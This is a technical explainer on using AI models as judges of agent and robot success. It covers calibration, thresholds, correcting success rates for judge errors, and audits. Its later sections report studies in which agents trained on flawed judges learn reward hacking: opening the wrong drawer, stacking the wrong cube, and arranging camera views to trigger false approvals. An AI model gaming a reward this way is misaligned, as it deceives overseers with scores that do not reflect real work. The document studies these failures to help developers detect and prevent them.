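The study also comes close to separating the two doubts. Confidence in perception had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.71 for confidence in reasoning, so confidence seems to have been a better guide to whether the agents had misread the scene than to whether they had made a bad plan. But a judge needs a different split, because low confidence in perception could mean either that a cave was dark or that the agent had misidentified a pig. The figures are also doubtful, because the combined score in this comparison has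 an ECE of 0.18, while the main results for what should be the same prompt range from 0.27 to 0.49.

The probability a robot's control program assigns to its chosen movements could also serve as a confidence score. But a program can assign high probability to reaching for the wrong cup. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) found that one program's probabilities distinguished successes from failures slightly worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.45. Further training on successful and failed attempts raised the AUROC to 0.73, while the robot's success rate fell from 58% to 55%.

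### What a threshold can do

A developer usually turns a score into a verdict with a threshold. If a false positive costs F and a false negative costs M, approving an attempt with probability p of success costs (1 − p)F on average and rejecting it costs pM. Approving is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5. If a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, it should be 0.8. Both thresholds assume that the confidence score p is calibrated.

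In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL on labelled attempts to judge a robot's success from 16 frames of each video. They found its yes-or-no answers too optimistic, so they used an attempt as a training example for the robot only if the judge's probability of "yes" was above 0.8. They then compared both rules with human labels on 40 attempts.

| Rule | Successes approved | Successes rejected | Failures approved | Failures rejected |
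|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain yes or no | 15 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Probability of "yes" above 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 16 |

The stricter rule removed six of the eight false positives but also lost five of the fifteen successes. The number of correct verdicts barely changed, from 25 to 26, but the share of approved attempts that were real successes rose from 65% to 83%. The lost successes mattered less because Guo and colleagues could generate hundreds more attempts with a video model.

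The same threshold would be a bad choice for a benchmark. The plain answers approved 23 attempts when 22 had succeeded, so their errors nearly cancelled out and the reported success rate of 57.5% was close to the true 55%. The threshold would lower the reported rate to 30%. These figures are rough because there were only 40 attempts, but in general, raising a threshold can reduce the number of failures approved and can never increase the number of successes approved.

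### Why a threshold may fail on new tasks

The correct score depends on how often the agent succeeds, even if the judge interprets the evidence equally well on every task. Suppose that half of all attempts at familiar tasks succeed, and that 0.9 is the correct score for an attempt given certain evidence. The evidence has then raised the odds of success from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, so it is nine times as likely after a success as after a failure. On a harder task where one attempt in ten succeeds, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same evidence raises them only to 1 to 1, so the correct score is 0.5. If the judge still reports 0.9, a threshold of 0.8 will accept these attempts even though half of them fail.

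A similar effect may have contributed to RoboJev's low scores, since 57% of the unfamiliar attempts succeeded, compared with 41% of those on the familiar robot. But that difference would raise a correct score of 0.5 to about 0.65 and change more extreme scores less, so it probably can't explain an average gap of 0.148. The judge must also have had trouble interpreting the new scenes, or the cameras must have shown less.

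The best threshold can vary widely with the model and the dataset. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), which tested models on text tasks, the best threshold for the probability of "yes" ranged from 0.05 to 0.63. The signal in *Have I Seen Enough?* had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 to 0.14 on data like its training data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. Its accuracy on that benchmark was 14% with the old threshold and 87% with one chosen on the benchmark's data. These figures add up to about 100%, as they would if the old threshold gave nearly every case the same answer and the new one gave nearly every case the opposite answer. The new threshold may therefore have done little more than pick the more common answer.

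Adjusting the temperature can make probabilities less extreme, but it leaves 0.5 unchanged. Every verdict at that threshold therefore stays the same, so adjusting the temperature can't replace moving the threshold. Huang and colleagues used a more flexible adjustment that can shift the scores as well as stretch them. When they tested VLAConf on altered versions of its simulated tasks, they refitted this adjustment for each set of tasks using labelled attempts. The errors were low, with an ECE between 0.02 and 0.04, but they don't show what a developer would get without labels from the new tasks.

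The number of labels limits how strict a threshold can be. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a system that raises an alarm when a robot seems likely to fail. To limit false alarms, the system sets its threshold using the alarm scores of attempts that succeeded. If the threshold is the highest of n such scores, a new success has at most a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it. The real-robot tests had only 12 to 14 successes for setting the threshold, so the system couldn't guarantee a false alarm rate below about 7%. A guarantee of 1% would require 99 successes, and it would hold only for new attempts that resemble them.

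## How do you check the judge and correct a success rate that rests on it?

A developer who has labelled attempts to set a threshold can use the same labels to measure the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR). With those two rates, anyone can correct a success rate that came from the judge. However, both scripts and people sometimes mislabel attempts, and those errors make the measured rates less accurate.

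### Errors in the scripts

Andrade and colleagues compared the original scripts of VisualWebArena, a benchmark for web agents, with human labels. The scripts rejected 96% of the attempts that people labeled failures but accepted only 58% of those labeled successes.

Some scripts tested for things the user hadn't asked for. In one group of tasks, the user asked the agent to find an item, but the script required the agent to open the item's own page. Others contained the wrong price or mishandled punctuation and time zones. A few scripts passed agents that had failed. One task was to subscribe to every forum whose name started with a certain letter and whose top posts pictured a certain object. If no forum qualified, an agent that did nothing could pass. Another script ran an image-recognition model over every picture on a page, including tiny thumbnails, and passed the agent if any picture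 seemed to match.

Andrade and colleagues repaired only the flaws with an unambiguous fix. The repaired scripts accepted 92% of the successes and rejected all the failures. They can still pass a lucky shortcut, such as buying the canvas print without comparing prices, because they test only some of the intermediate states.

A flawed script distorts the measured quality of the judge. The published figures imply that about 29% of the attempts in this comparison were successes, so a judge that always agreed with people would have scored a TPR and a TNR of only about 0.85 against the original scripts. A flawed script can also make the judge look better than it is. If both ignore prices, for example, they will agree about the canvas print.

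*BEDD*, the dataset of fuzzy Minecraft tasks, has similar problems. It counts a human player's demonstration as successful if the player ended the episode by hand. In one recording of the cave-finding task, the player ended the episode within two seconds, probably by a misclick, which counts as a success. In another 67 recordings, the player found a cave but kept exploring without ending the episode, so these count as failures.

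### What it takes to get labels from people

BEDD's human judgments come from the 2022 BASALT competition (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*). The competition's agents had to find a cave, make and photograph a waterfall, build an animal pen, or build a house in the style of a village. Paid workers watched videos of two agents attempting the same task from the same starting point, then chose the better agent or declared a draw.

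The organisers accepted only workers who had at least 10,000 approved jobs and an approval rate of at least 99%, and who had passed a Minecraft quiz. They still discarded 417 answers, about 12% of the total, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant justifications. That left 3,049 answers from 65 workers. An answer took about five minutes on average, and the work cost $14,849 in total, or nearly $5 per usable answer.

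Workers declared a draw in 28% of comparisons for the cave task, 31% for the waterfall task and 44% for each of the two building tasks. The year before, 80% of all comparisons were draws. The agents had improved since then, but the organisers had also switched from contractors to a crowdsourcing site, so the drop may be due more to the change of workers than to better agents.

BEDD uses comparisons because it is hard to score a half-finished job on its own. A draw between two houses could mean both are good or both are bad, so comparisons produce a ranking, not a success rate. The yes-or-no questions that workers also answered, such as whether the player had made a waterfall, are more useful for checking a judge, but they miss some of what people care about. The winning agent made waterfalls almost as often as human players did, but it chose worse locations and took worse pictures.

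*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) warned that human ratings can vary a lot. The competition still used them, because any other measure would probably need the kind of formal definition that these tasks lack. BEDD suggests an easy way to test the ratings, which is to include an agent that acts at random. This agent should do badly on everything except avoiding harm to the village.

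### Comparing a Minecraft judge with people

*MCU* includes AutoEval, a video judge that runs on GPT-4o. The model first writes criteria for the task under six headings: progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors, and creativity. It then views one in every 30 frames of the recording and gives a score from 0 to 1 under each heading.

Twenty expert players each spent an hour rating attempts from a collection of 500 covering 60 tasks. They compared two attempts at the same task and could answer that one was better, that the two tied, or that both were bad. The researchers then tested whether AutoEval picked the same winner as the players, using only the 236 pairs where the players had picked one.

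The 91.5% agreement that MCU reports is an average of F1 scores over the six headings. An F1 score combines the share of a judge's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. For progress, the heading closest to success, the score was 84. By type of task, the progress score was 100 for survival and exploration, 85 for building, 73 for mining and 62 for crafting.

Players also rated single attempts, and AutoEval's scores correlated with their ratings almost as strongly as the players' ratings correlated with each other. For progress, the correlation was 0.78 between AutoEval and players, and 0.83 between players. For creativity, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.69.

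None of these figures is a TPR or a TNR, so we can't use them to correct a success rate. A judge can correctly pick the better of two failures and still call it a success, and the comparison left out pairs in which both attempts were bad. Correlation can also miss inflated scores, because it stays the same if a judge adds 0.2 to every score. Measuring success rates with AutoEval would also require pass-or-fail labels.

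### Deriving the correction

Let SR be the agent's true success rate. The judge approves a share TPR of the successes and a share 1 − TNR of the failures, so the rate it reports is, on average,

observed = SR × TPR + (1 − SR) × (1 − TNR).

Collecting the terms that contain SR gives

observed = (1 − TNR) + SR × (TPR + TNR − 1),

and solving for SR gives

SR = (observed − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

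Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

In the MineNPC-Task study, 145 of 216 Minecraft subtasks (67.1%) counted as successes. The table shows what the true success rate would be if the judge had the same error rates as Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 had when judging web and desktop agents.

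| | Lenient judge | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| TNR | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Observed rate | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Calculation | (0.671 − 0.45) / 0.49 | (0.671 − 0.22) / 0.64 |
| Corrected rate | about 45% | about 71% |

The borrowed rates only illustrate the arithmetic. Nobody has measured the error rates of the MineNPC-Task judge, so neither answer is a re-estimate of the published result. But the example shows that, without those error rates, the published 67.1% could come from an agent that fails more than half the time or from one that succeeds seven times in ten.

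The stricter judge also passes some failures, yet its correction raises the success rate. This is because it rejects some successes too, and a good agent gives it more successes to reject. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate is

(1 − TNR) / (2 − TPR − TNR).

The lenient judge overstates the agent's success rate when the true rate is below 88% and understates it above that. For the stricter judge, the threshold is 61%.

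The formula can also show that the measured error rates don't apply to the agent being tested. Even if an agent failed every time, the lenient judge would mark about 45% of its attempts as successes. If the judge marks only 30% as successes over a large number of attempts, the corrected success rate is negative, and the TNR must have come from failures unlike this agent's.

### How precise is the corrected rate?

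The correction divides by TPR + TNR − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the outcome. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other numbers. If people have labelled m₀ failures and m₁ successes, and the judge has evaluated n other attempts, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − SR)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + SR² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / J²

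where p is the observed rate.

If the error rates in the table came from 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled successes, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected success rate would be 27% to 62% with the lenient judge and 58% to 84% with the stricter one, using the small-sample adjustments that Lee, Zeng and colleagues use. The uncorrected 67.1% would have a narrower interval, 61% to 73%, but 67.1% may be far from the true success rate. These intervals treat the 216 subtasks as independent, but subtasks from the same request share a player and a world, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

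Running the judge on more attempts reduces only the first term. Even with unlimited attempts, the lenient judge's margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. If people instead labelled 200 random attempts by the agent and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 7 points. In the stricter judge's case, the margin would be 8 points using the judge and 6 using only the human labels.

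According to a formula in the same paper, a judge whose TPR and TNR are equal needs both to be above roughly 0.85 before the correction can beat plain human labelling with the same number of labels. If both are 0.90, the correction does better when the true success rate is between 17% and 83%. RoboJev's balanced accuracy suggests that it would qualify on the familiar robot but not in unfamiliar settings. On a benchmark of chatbot answers, none of the seven judges that Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close.

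There is a way to use the judge without depending on it so heavily. A method called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for an unusual sample:

SR = success rate in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample).

Suppose people find that 48% of a random sample succeeded, while the judge approved 70% of the sample and 67% of the other attempts. The sample was probably a little easier than the rest, so the method lowers the human estimate by the 3-point difference multiplied by a weight, λ. The method sets λ to minimise the variance, which for the lenient judge gives about 0.55, so the estimate is 0.48 − 0.55 × 0.03, or about 46%. For a useless judge, λ is close to zero and the estimate is essentially the human one.

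### Errors over several steps

An agent that works through a plan depends on several verdicts in a row. Suppose 90% of the steps a judge accepts are really done, and its errors are independent. If it accepts all five steps of a plan, the chance that all five are done is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

The relevant figure here is the share of approvals that are correct, SR × TPR / observed success rate. In the example, it is 90% for the stricter judge and 63% for the lenient one. If the lenient judge approved every step of a set of five-step plans, only about 10% of those plans would be correct at every step.

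Real errors are rarely independent. The share of sound plans would be 90% if all the bad approvals fell in the same few plans, but only 50% if no plan contained more than one. The order of the steps also matters, because a later success can confirm an earlier one. For example, an agent that has crafted planks must have had logs. But fetching water doesn't confirm that the agent planted seeds first, because it can fetch water either way. A benchmark that reports success by step should therefore also check some finished plans as a whole.

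### When the error rates change

The correction assumes that the judge has the same TPR and TNR on the new attempts as on the labelled ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues consider this reasonable if the judge and its prompt stay the same, and they point out that the formula then works even if the new agent's success rate is very different from the rate in the labelled attempts. PPI++ lacks this advantage because it needs labels from the agent under test.

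A judge's true negative rate (TNR) is an average over different kinds of failure, so it can change when the agent changes, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge catches 90% of failures where the agent drops an object and 20% of failures where it puts an object in the wrong place. If an agent's failures are split evenly between the two, the TNR is 0.55. If a better agent never drops anything but still puts objects in the wrong place, the TNR falls to 0.20.

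The web results from Andrade and colleagues show how wrong a corrected success rate can be when the judge's error rates come from a different agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the Gemini agent more leniently than it judged the weaker GPT-4o agent. It approved about half of the GPT-4o agent's attempts, when 31% had succeeded. Correcting that figure with the error rates from the Gemini agent would give a success rate below zero. Using the GPT-4o agent's error rates to correct the Gemini agent's figure would give about 80% instead of 47%.

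Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the effect of using one shared set of judge error rates to compare two models. The models answered exam questions, so the judge had no actions or camera frames to interpret. The table shows the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 minus that of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Subject | True difference | Uncorrected | Shared error rates | Separate error rates | PPI++ |
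|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put it 33 points behind Qwen, with a confidence interval of −49 to −19. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the same rates could not fit both models. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed most of the bias, but the interval, −64 to +53, was too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead.

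Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether the two values differ by more than chance would explain. This check would have caught the problem in biology but not the one in maths, where chance could explain the difference in J but the shared correction still produced a false winner. When two agents have similar success rates, a small difference in how the judge treats them can determine which one appears better.

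### Designing an audit

An audit is a set of attempts that people label to measure the judge's accuracy. The labellers should see more than the judge did, such as the full recording, the event log or the hidden state of the game. Otherwise they may share its mistakes and make it look more accurate than it is. They should not see the judge's verdict while labelling, and at least two people should label some of the same attempts to show how often labellers disagree.

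The sample needs enough failures to estimate the judge's TNR. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, 100 random attempts will contain about ten failures. A judge that catches eight of them has a measured TNR of 0.80, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.44 to 0.97. An auditor can find more failures by labelling extra attempts from the same agent. Failures from a weaker agent are easier to collect, but they may also be easier for the judge to spot.

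The best ratio of successes to failures to label depends on the judge. For a fixed number of labels, the formula gives the lowest variance with about five failures for every two successes with the lenient judge, and one failure for every two successes with the stricter one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first to get rough error rates, then deciding how to split the rest. The gain can be small. With 200 labels, using the best ratio would reduce the margin of error with the lenient judge by less than a percentage point.

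People who check only the attempts that the judge approved will learn how many approvals were right, but they can't work out the TPR or the TNR from this. If they label random samples of both approvals and rejections, they can combine them:

SR = observed × (share of approvals that succeeded) + (1 − observed) × (share of rejections that succeeded).

For the lenient judge, this gives 0.671 × 0.632 + 0.329 × 0.082, or 45% again. The formula is convenient for a single benchmark run, but it doesn't carry over to an agent with a different success rate, because both shares would change even if the TPR and TNR stayed the same.

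An audit should also report error rates separately for each kind of claim, such as having an item, handing it over or building something in the right place. AutoEval's scores of 62 for crafting and 100 for exploration suggest that a single average can hide large differences. But 200 labels spread over eight kinds of claim leave only 25 for each, so it makes sense to let scripts check possession and use most of the labels for claims where the judge's evidence is weak.

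When developers change the judge, they can run the new one on the recordings that people have already labelled. A new agent needs new labels, because it may fail in new ways. Developers who publish a corrected rate should also report the uncorrected rate, the TPR and TNR with the number of labels used to estimate each, and the agent and tasks that the labels came from. If J is low or differs between agents, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable answer.

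## What happens when an agent is trained on the judge's verdicts?

Correcting a benchmark score for the judge's errors works because judging an attempt doesn't change the attempt. In training, the verdicts change what the agent does next, which changes its mix of failures and therefore the judge's error rates.

An agent can learn fairly well from a judge that makes many random errors. The lenient judge in the correction example approves 94% of successes and 45% of failures. If every failure had the same 45% chance of approval, a success would earn about twice as much reward on average as a failure, and training would slowly improve the agent.

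Errors that cluster on one kind of failure are more dangerous. The invented judge that catches 90% of failures where the agent drops an object catches only 20% of those where it puts the object in the wrong place. If each approval gives a reward of 1, a drop earns 0.1 on average and a wrong placement earns 0.8. An agent that mostly drops things can therefore earn eight times as much by learning to put them in the wrong place. Training it to imitate approved attempts has a similar effect, because the training data would include 80% of wrong placements but only 10% of drops.

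The agent must also be able to make the mistake that the judge rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training language models with faulty checkers, concludes that a model can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can produce whatever triggers it. The review covers an experiment on maths problems in which 88% of the false positives were empty answers and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed.

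### The wrong drawer

The clearest evidence from robots comes from *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which a simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm failed the task but pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further.

The researchers started with a control program that had learned from demonstrations, then trained it further by reinforcement learning. The reward came from Robometer, a specialised robot judge, which received eight frames of each attempt and returned a probability of success. For comparison, they trained the same starting program on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each training run used 5,040 attempts. They then tested every trained program from the same 512 starting points.

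| Source of reward | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 68.7% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 47.6% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | 51.2% |
| Simulator's completion signal | 31.1% | 15.7% | 53.2% |

Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. All five Robometer runs showed this pattern, as did three runs with RoboReward 8B, the judge that Lee and colleagues trained. Training on the completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged, so the robot could improve at the task without making that mistake much more often.

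The success rate also understates the damage, because a robot that opens both drawers still counts as a success. In a larger set of eight Robometer runs, about half of the additional successes also opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm, compared with about a quarter under the completion signal.

Luo and colleagues then ran the programs on a physical arm with a matching cabinet, without further training, for 120 trials per condition. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on the completion signal. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in failure rates between the two rewards is 4 to 25 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Success rose from 10.8% to 20.0% with the completion signal and to 17.5% with Robometer, though the Robometer gain is small enough to be chance.

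### Why the usual checks missed it

Before training, a developer would normally check that the judge separates successes from failures. Robometer passed this check, with an AUROC of 0.850 on the initial program's attempts. But its AUROC for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures alone was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

The first number is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 opened the wrong drawer and 352 failed in other ways, mostly by making little progress. Robometer separated those other failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.914, so

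(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

The easy failures make up 83% of the total and dominate the average.

Robometer seems to recognise the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction names. When Luo and colleagues rescored a larger set of recordings with the instruction "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher, at 0.75 against 0.60. With "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt scored below 0.02.

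Success rose during training, which is the other usual check. Robometer's own scores would have been a worse guide, because they rose more in the programs trained on Robometer (by 0.137 on average) than in those trained on the completion signal (by 0.062), although the second group opened the right drawer more often.

### How training multiplies a mistake

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the agent's original behaviour. If training finds the best possible balance between reward and this penalty, the result has a simple form:

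new share ∝ old share × exp(reward/β)

Here an attempt's share is how often the agent produces it, and β is the strength of the penalty. The ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 100%. The smaller β is, the further the agent can move from its original behaviour towards attempts that earn a high reward.

Suppose successes and wrong-drawer failures both score β higher than other failures. This gap is illustrative and does not come from the experiment. The shares of both then grow by a factor of e, about 2.72, relative to the share of other failures.

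| Outcome | Old share | Multiplier | Product | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 2.72 | 46.8 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 2.72 | 38.3 | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 1 | 68.7 | 45% |
| Total | 100% | | 153.8 | 100% |

The wrong-drawer failures become more common during training even though they never outscore the successes, because they only have to score above the average attempt. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts.

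More training on the same reward wouldn't fix this. The ratio of successes to wrong-drawer failures stays at 17.2 to 14.1 however small β gets, because training multiplies both by the same factor. If training eliminated every other failure, the robot would open the right drawer 55% of the time and the wrong one 45%.

If the judge scores the wrong drawer even slightly higher than the right one, strong training eventually favours the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues saw this in a restricted version of the experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random input to the control program. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, and successes fell from 12 to 4. A developer would notice that, but the milder case is easier to miss because success is rising.

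The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial program's 512 attempts, choosing β to match the increase in Robometer's score. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. Over eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. For a different judge and starting program, the formula predicted a 33-point gain in success, but the measured gain was 16.

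One reason for the gap is that reweighting can only change how often the agent does things it already does, while real training also creates new behaviour. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which studies language models, gives another. Training often has little or no penalty for drifting, and the same parameters control the model's answers to every prompt, so what the model learns from one prompt affects its answers to others. In the paper's experiments, false positives that held across more prompts led to more exploitation. This effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. A robot that learns many tasks with one control program might have the same problem, but these experiments don't test that.

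### A prediction made before training

An explanation is more convincing when it predicts a result than when it is fitted to one afterward, so Luo and colleagues tried a second task. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block with another cube nearby. They wrote down their prediction for each of three arrangements before training on it.

The initial program chose a cube mainly by its position, so swapping the cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. Robometer's scores also depended on position. When both cubes were red, they were higher for stacks that used the cube in the second position, whichever cube that was. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would teach the robot to take the cube from the second position.

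| Position of the right cube | Colour of the other cube | Prediction for wrong stacks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly the same red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Nearly the same red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Nearly the same red, or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions held. In the first arrangement, training on true success instead of Robometer's score eliminated wrong stacks. In the last arrangement, some attempts had a blue cube, and Robometer scored those very low. Since the robot learned one habit for both colours, these low scores outweighed the preference for the second position.

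Success reached 88% in the second arrangement, which differs from the first only in where the cubes are. A developer who tested only that arrangement would probably have concluded that Robometer could tell the two red cubes apart.

### When only the judged success rises

In the drawer experiment, the robot already opened the right drawer about one time in six, so training had some real successes to reinforce. A robot that starts with random movements has no real successes, so if its judge mistakes some failures for successes, training may reinforce only those failures.

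Schroeder and colleagues trained robots on 40 tasks, in four simulators and on a real arm, using a judge's running estimate of progress as the only reward. They compared its judge's assessment of each trained robot's success with the robot's actual success.

With GPT-5 or Gemini as the judge, the judged success rate was high on many failed tasks even though the true rate was near zero. Robots learned to arrange the camera or objects in ways that triggered the judges' mistakes, such as misreading a blocked view. This is reward hacking, or getting a high reward without doing the task. With SOLE-R1, the paper's own judge, the judged success rate was correctly low on most failed tasks. Robots trained on SOLE-R1 succeeded at least half the time on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini.

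The comparison probably overstates how badly the judges were fooled. Schroeder and colleagues averaged the highest progress score from each attempt. If a judge's scores fluctuate, its highest score will be too high even when its typical score is about right. But this can't explain why the robots failed to learn most of the tasks.

The robot's initial ability may matter as much as the judge. Robometer and similar judges produced almost no success in these tests outside one simulator. But in *Robometer* (2026), the paper that introduced the judge, training with it raised a real robot's success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. That robot used a pre-trained control program, so it already did the task some of the time. Training with RoboReward got the same robot to 55%. The paper attributes the gap to RoboReward's tendency to give top scores to attempts that picked up the wrong object.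 Luo and colleagues later found the same kind of mistake in Robometer.

Demonstrations don't necessarily prevent reward hacking. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, using a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL as the judge. The judge often reported success before the robot had finished. The judge's reward rose steadily during training, but the robot never completed the task.

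### Checking the agent's failures first

The drawer and stacking results suggest a test that a developer can run before training. Luo and colleagues describe it in four steps:

1. Run the initial program on the evaluation tasks.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the judge.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace.

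If the wrong-object failures score higher than attempts overall, training will probably make them more common. This test correctly predicted the outcome in all nine main studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. It needed between 120 and 512 attempts, which a person could label from video if no simulator were available. In recordings of the initial program on the physical arm, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59 and all attempts averaged 0.10, so the test would have correctly predicted an increase in those failures too.

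The last step, choosing what to compare a failure's score with, takes some judgment. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt, so its score should be compared with the average of all attempts. In the stacking task, the robot nearly always chooses between two cubes, so wrong stacks should be compared with correct ones. Using the overall average there would have given a false alarm in the second arrangement, where wrong stacks scored about 0.52 and the average was 0.34. A developer who doesn't know which behaviours can replace each other may not know which comparison to trust.

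The test also covers only failures that the initial program already makes and that somebody has thought to label. For a Minecraft agent, a developer could label attempts in which the agent mined the wrong kind of log or took wheat from the player's chest, but couldn't test a trick the agent hasn't discovered yet. So it makes sense to label some attempts during training too.

### Hiding what the robot shouldn't have moved

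If the test gives a warning, the developer has to change the reward. Training more gently isn't enough, because wrong-drawer failures had already increased at every checkpoint that Luo and colleagues measured. They also tried subtracting the score an attempt got when the instruction named the upper drawer, but this made the reward worse, ranking wrong-drawer failures above successes about 80% of the time.

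The paper's most successful repair changes the images the judge sees and leaves the judge itself unchanged. After each simulated attempt, the software redraws the eight moments the judge will see, with every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original position. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now looks like one in which no drawer moved. The average score for such attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average for successful attempts hardly changed, from 0.64 to 0.61.

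Training on the redrawn pictures raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as with training on the completion signal. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks fell to zero. On the physical arm, programs trained on the redrawn pictures ended with the wrong drawer open in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on the original pictures. Redrawing the pictures without moving the objects back didn't help, so the improvement came from moving them back.

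A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. In 85 of its 88 successes, the initial program had moved another drawer at least that far. Training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair needs a simulator that can restore and edit past states. Such a simulator can often test success directly, as it could in both of these tasks, so the repair is most useful when nobody has written the success condition as a program. The repair also hides side effects. If a robot opens the middle drawer and knocks over a vase, the software puts the vase back before the judge sees the picture.

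If people can label some attempts, a small specialised judge may be enough. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 labelled attempts, including some by programs that had learned to exploit a judge. Training a different initial program with this judge alone raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying the judge's score by Robometer's gave no further benefit.

### Using demonstrations to reword the instruction

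Gumbsch and colleagues used demonstrations to improve the judge's instructions before training the robot. They cut each demonstration into clips that all began at the start and ended one step later each time. Only clips that ran to completion counted as successes. A second model looked at the judge's mistakes and proposed a new description of the task, which they kept if it improved

score = TNR + 0.01 × TPR.

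The small weight on the true positive rate (TPR) makes avoiding false positives the priority. But a prompt that always answered "failure" would score 1.00 and a perfect one only 1.01, so the search could easily settle on a prompt that rejects everything. The search was repeated ten times to avoid this.

On a task where a robot had to pick up a can and put it in a bin, the false positive rate fell from 26.1% to zero and the true positive rate fell from 100% to 68.8%. That is a reasonable trade for training, because rewarding about two-thirds of a robot's successes and none of its failures still gives it a good incentive to succeed. The same preference for strictness led Guo and colleagues to use a threshold of 0.8.

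These rates come from the three demonstrations used to choose the prompt, so they are probably too optimistic. The better evidence is that robots trained with the new prompts improved, with success rates rising by up to 40 points in one set of simulated tasks. After about 100 attempts at putting a lid on a pot, a real robot's success rate was about 20 points higher than with the original prompt, and similar to that from training on a hand-written success criterion.

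The method is well suited to judges that report success too early, because every failure in its data is a successful attempt that isn't finished yet. None of the demonstrations shows the robot opening the wrong drawer or stacking the wrong cube. A prompt chosen this way might happen to describe the right object more clearly, but the data can't be used to test whether it does.

Schroeder and colleagues found that real failures also matter when training a judge. They trained one version of SOLE-R1 without real failures, using successful videos with some sections reversed to imitate setbacks. Robots trained on this version did more reward hacking, for example by hovering near an object or lining it up without finishing the task.

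### A game agent that practises on its own scores

SIMA 2 has also trained on a model's verdicts. Most of its reinforcement learning used programs to check success, but the SIMA Team also trained it in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it hadn't trained on before. There, Gemini scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, using a rubric that covered whether the agent finished the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counted as success. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts.

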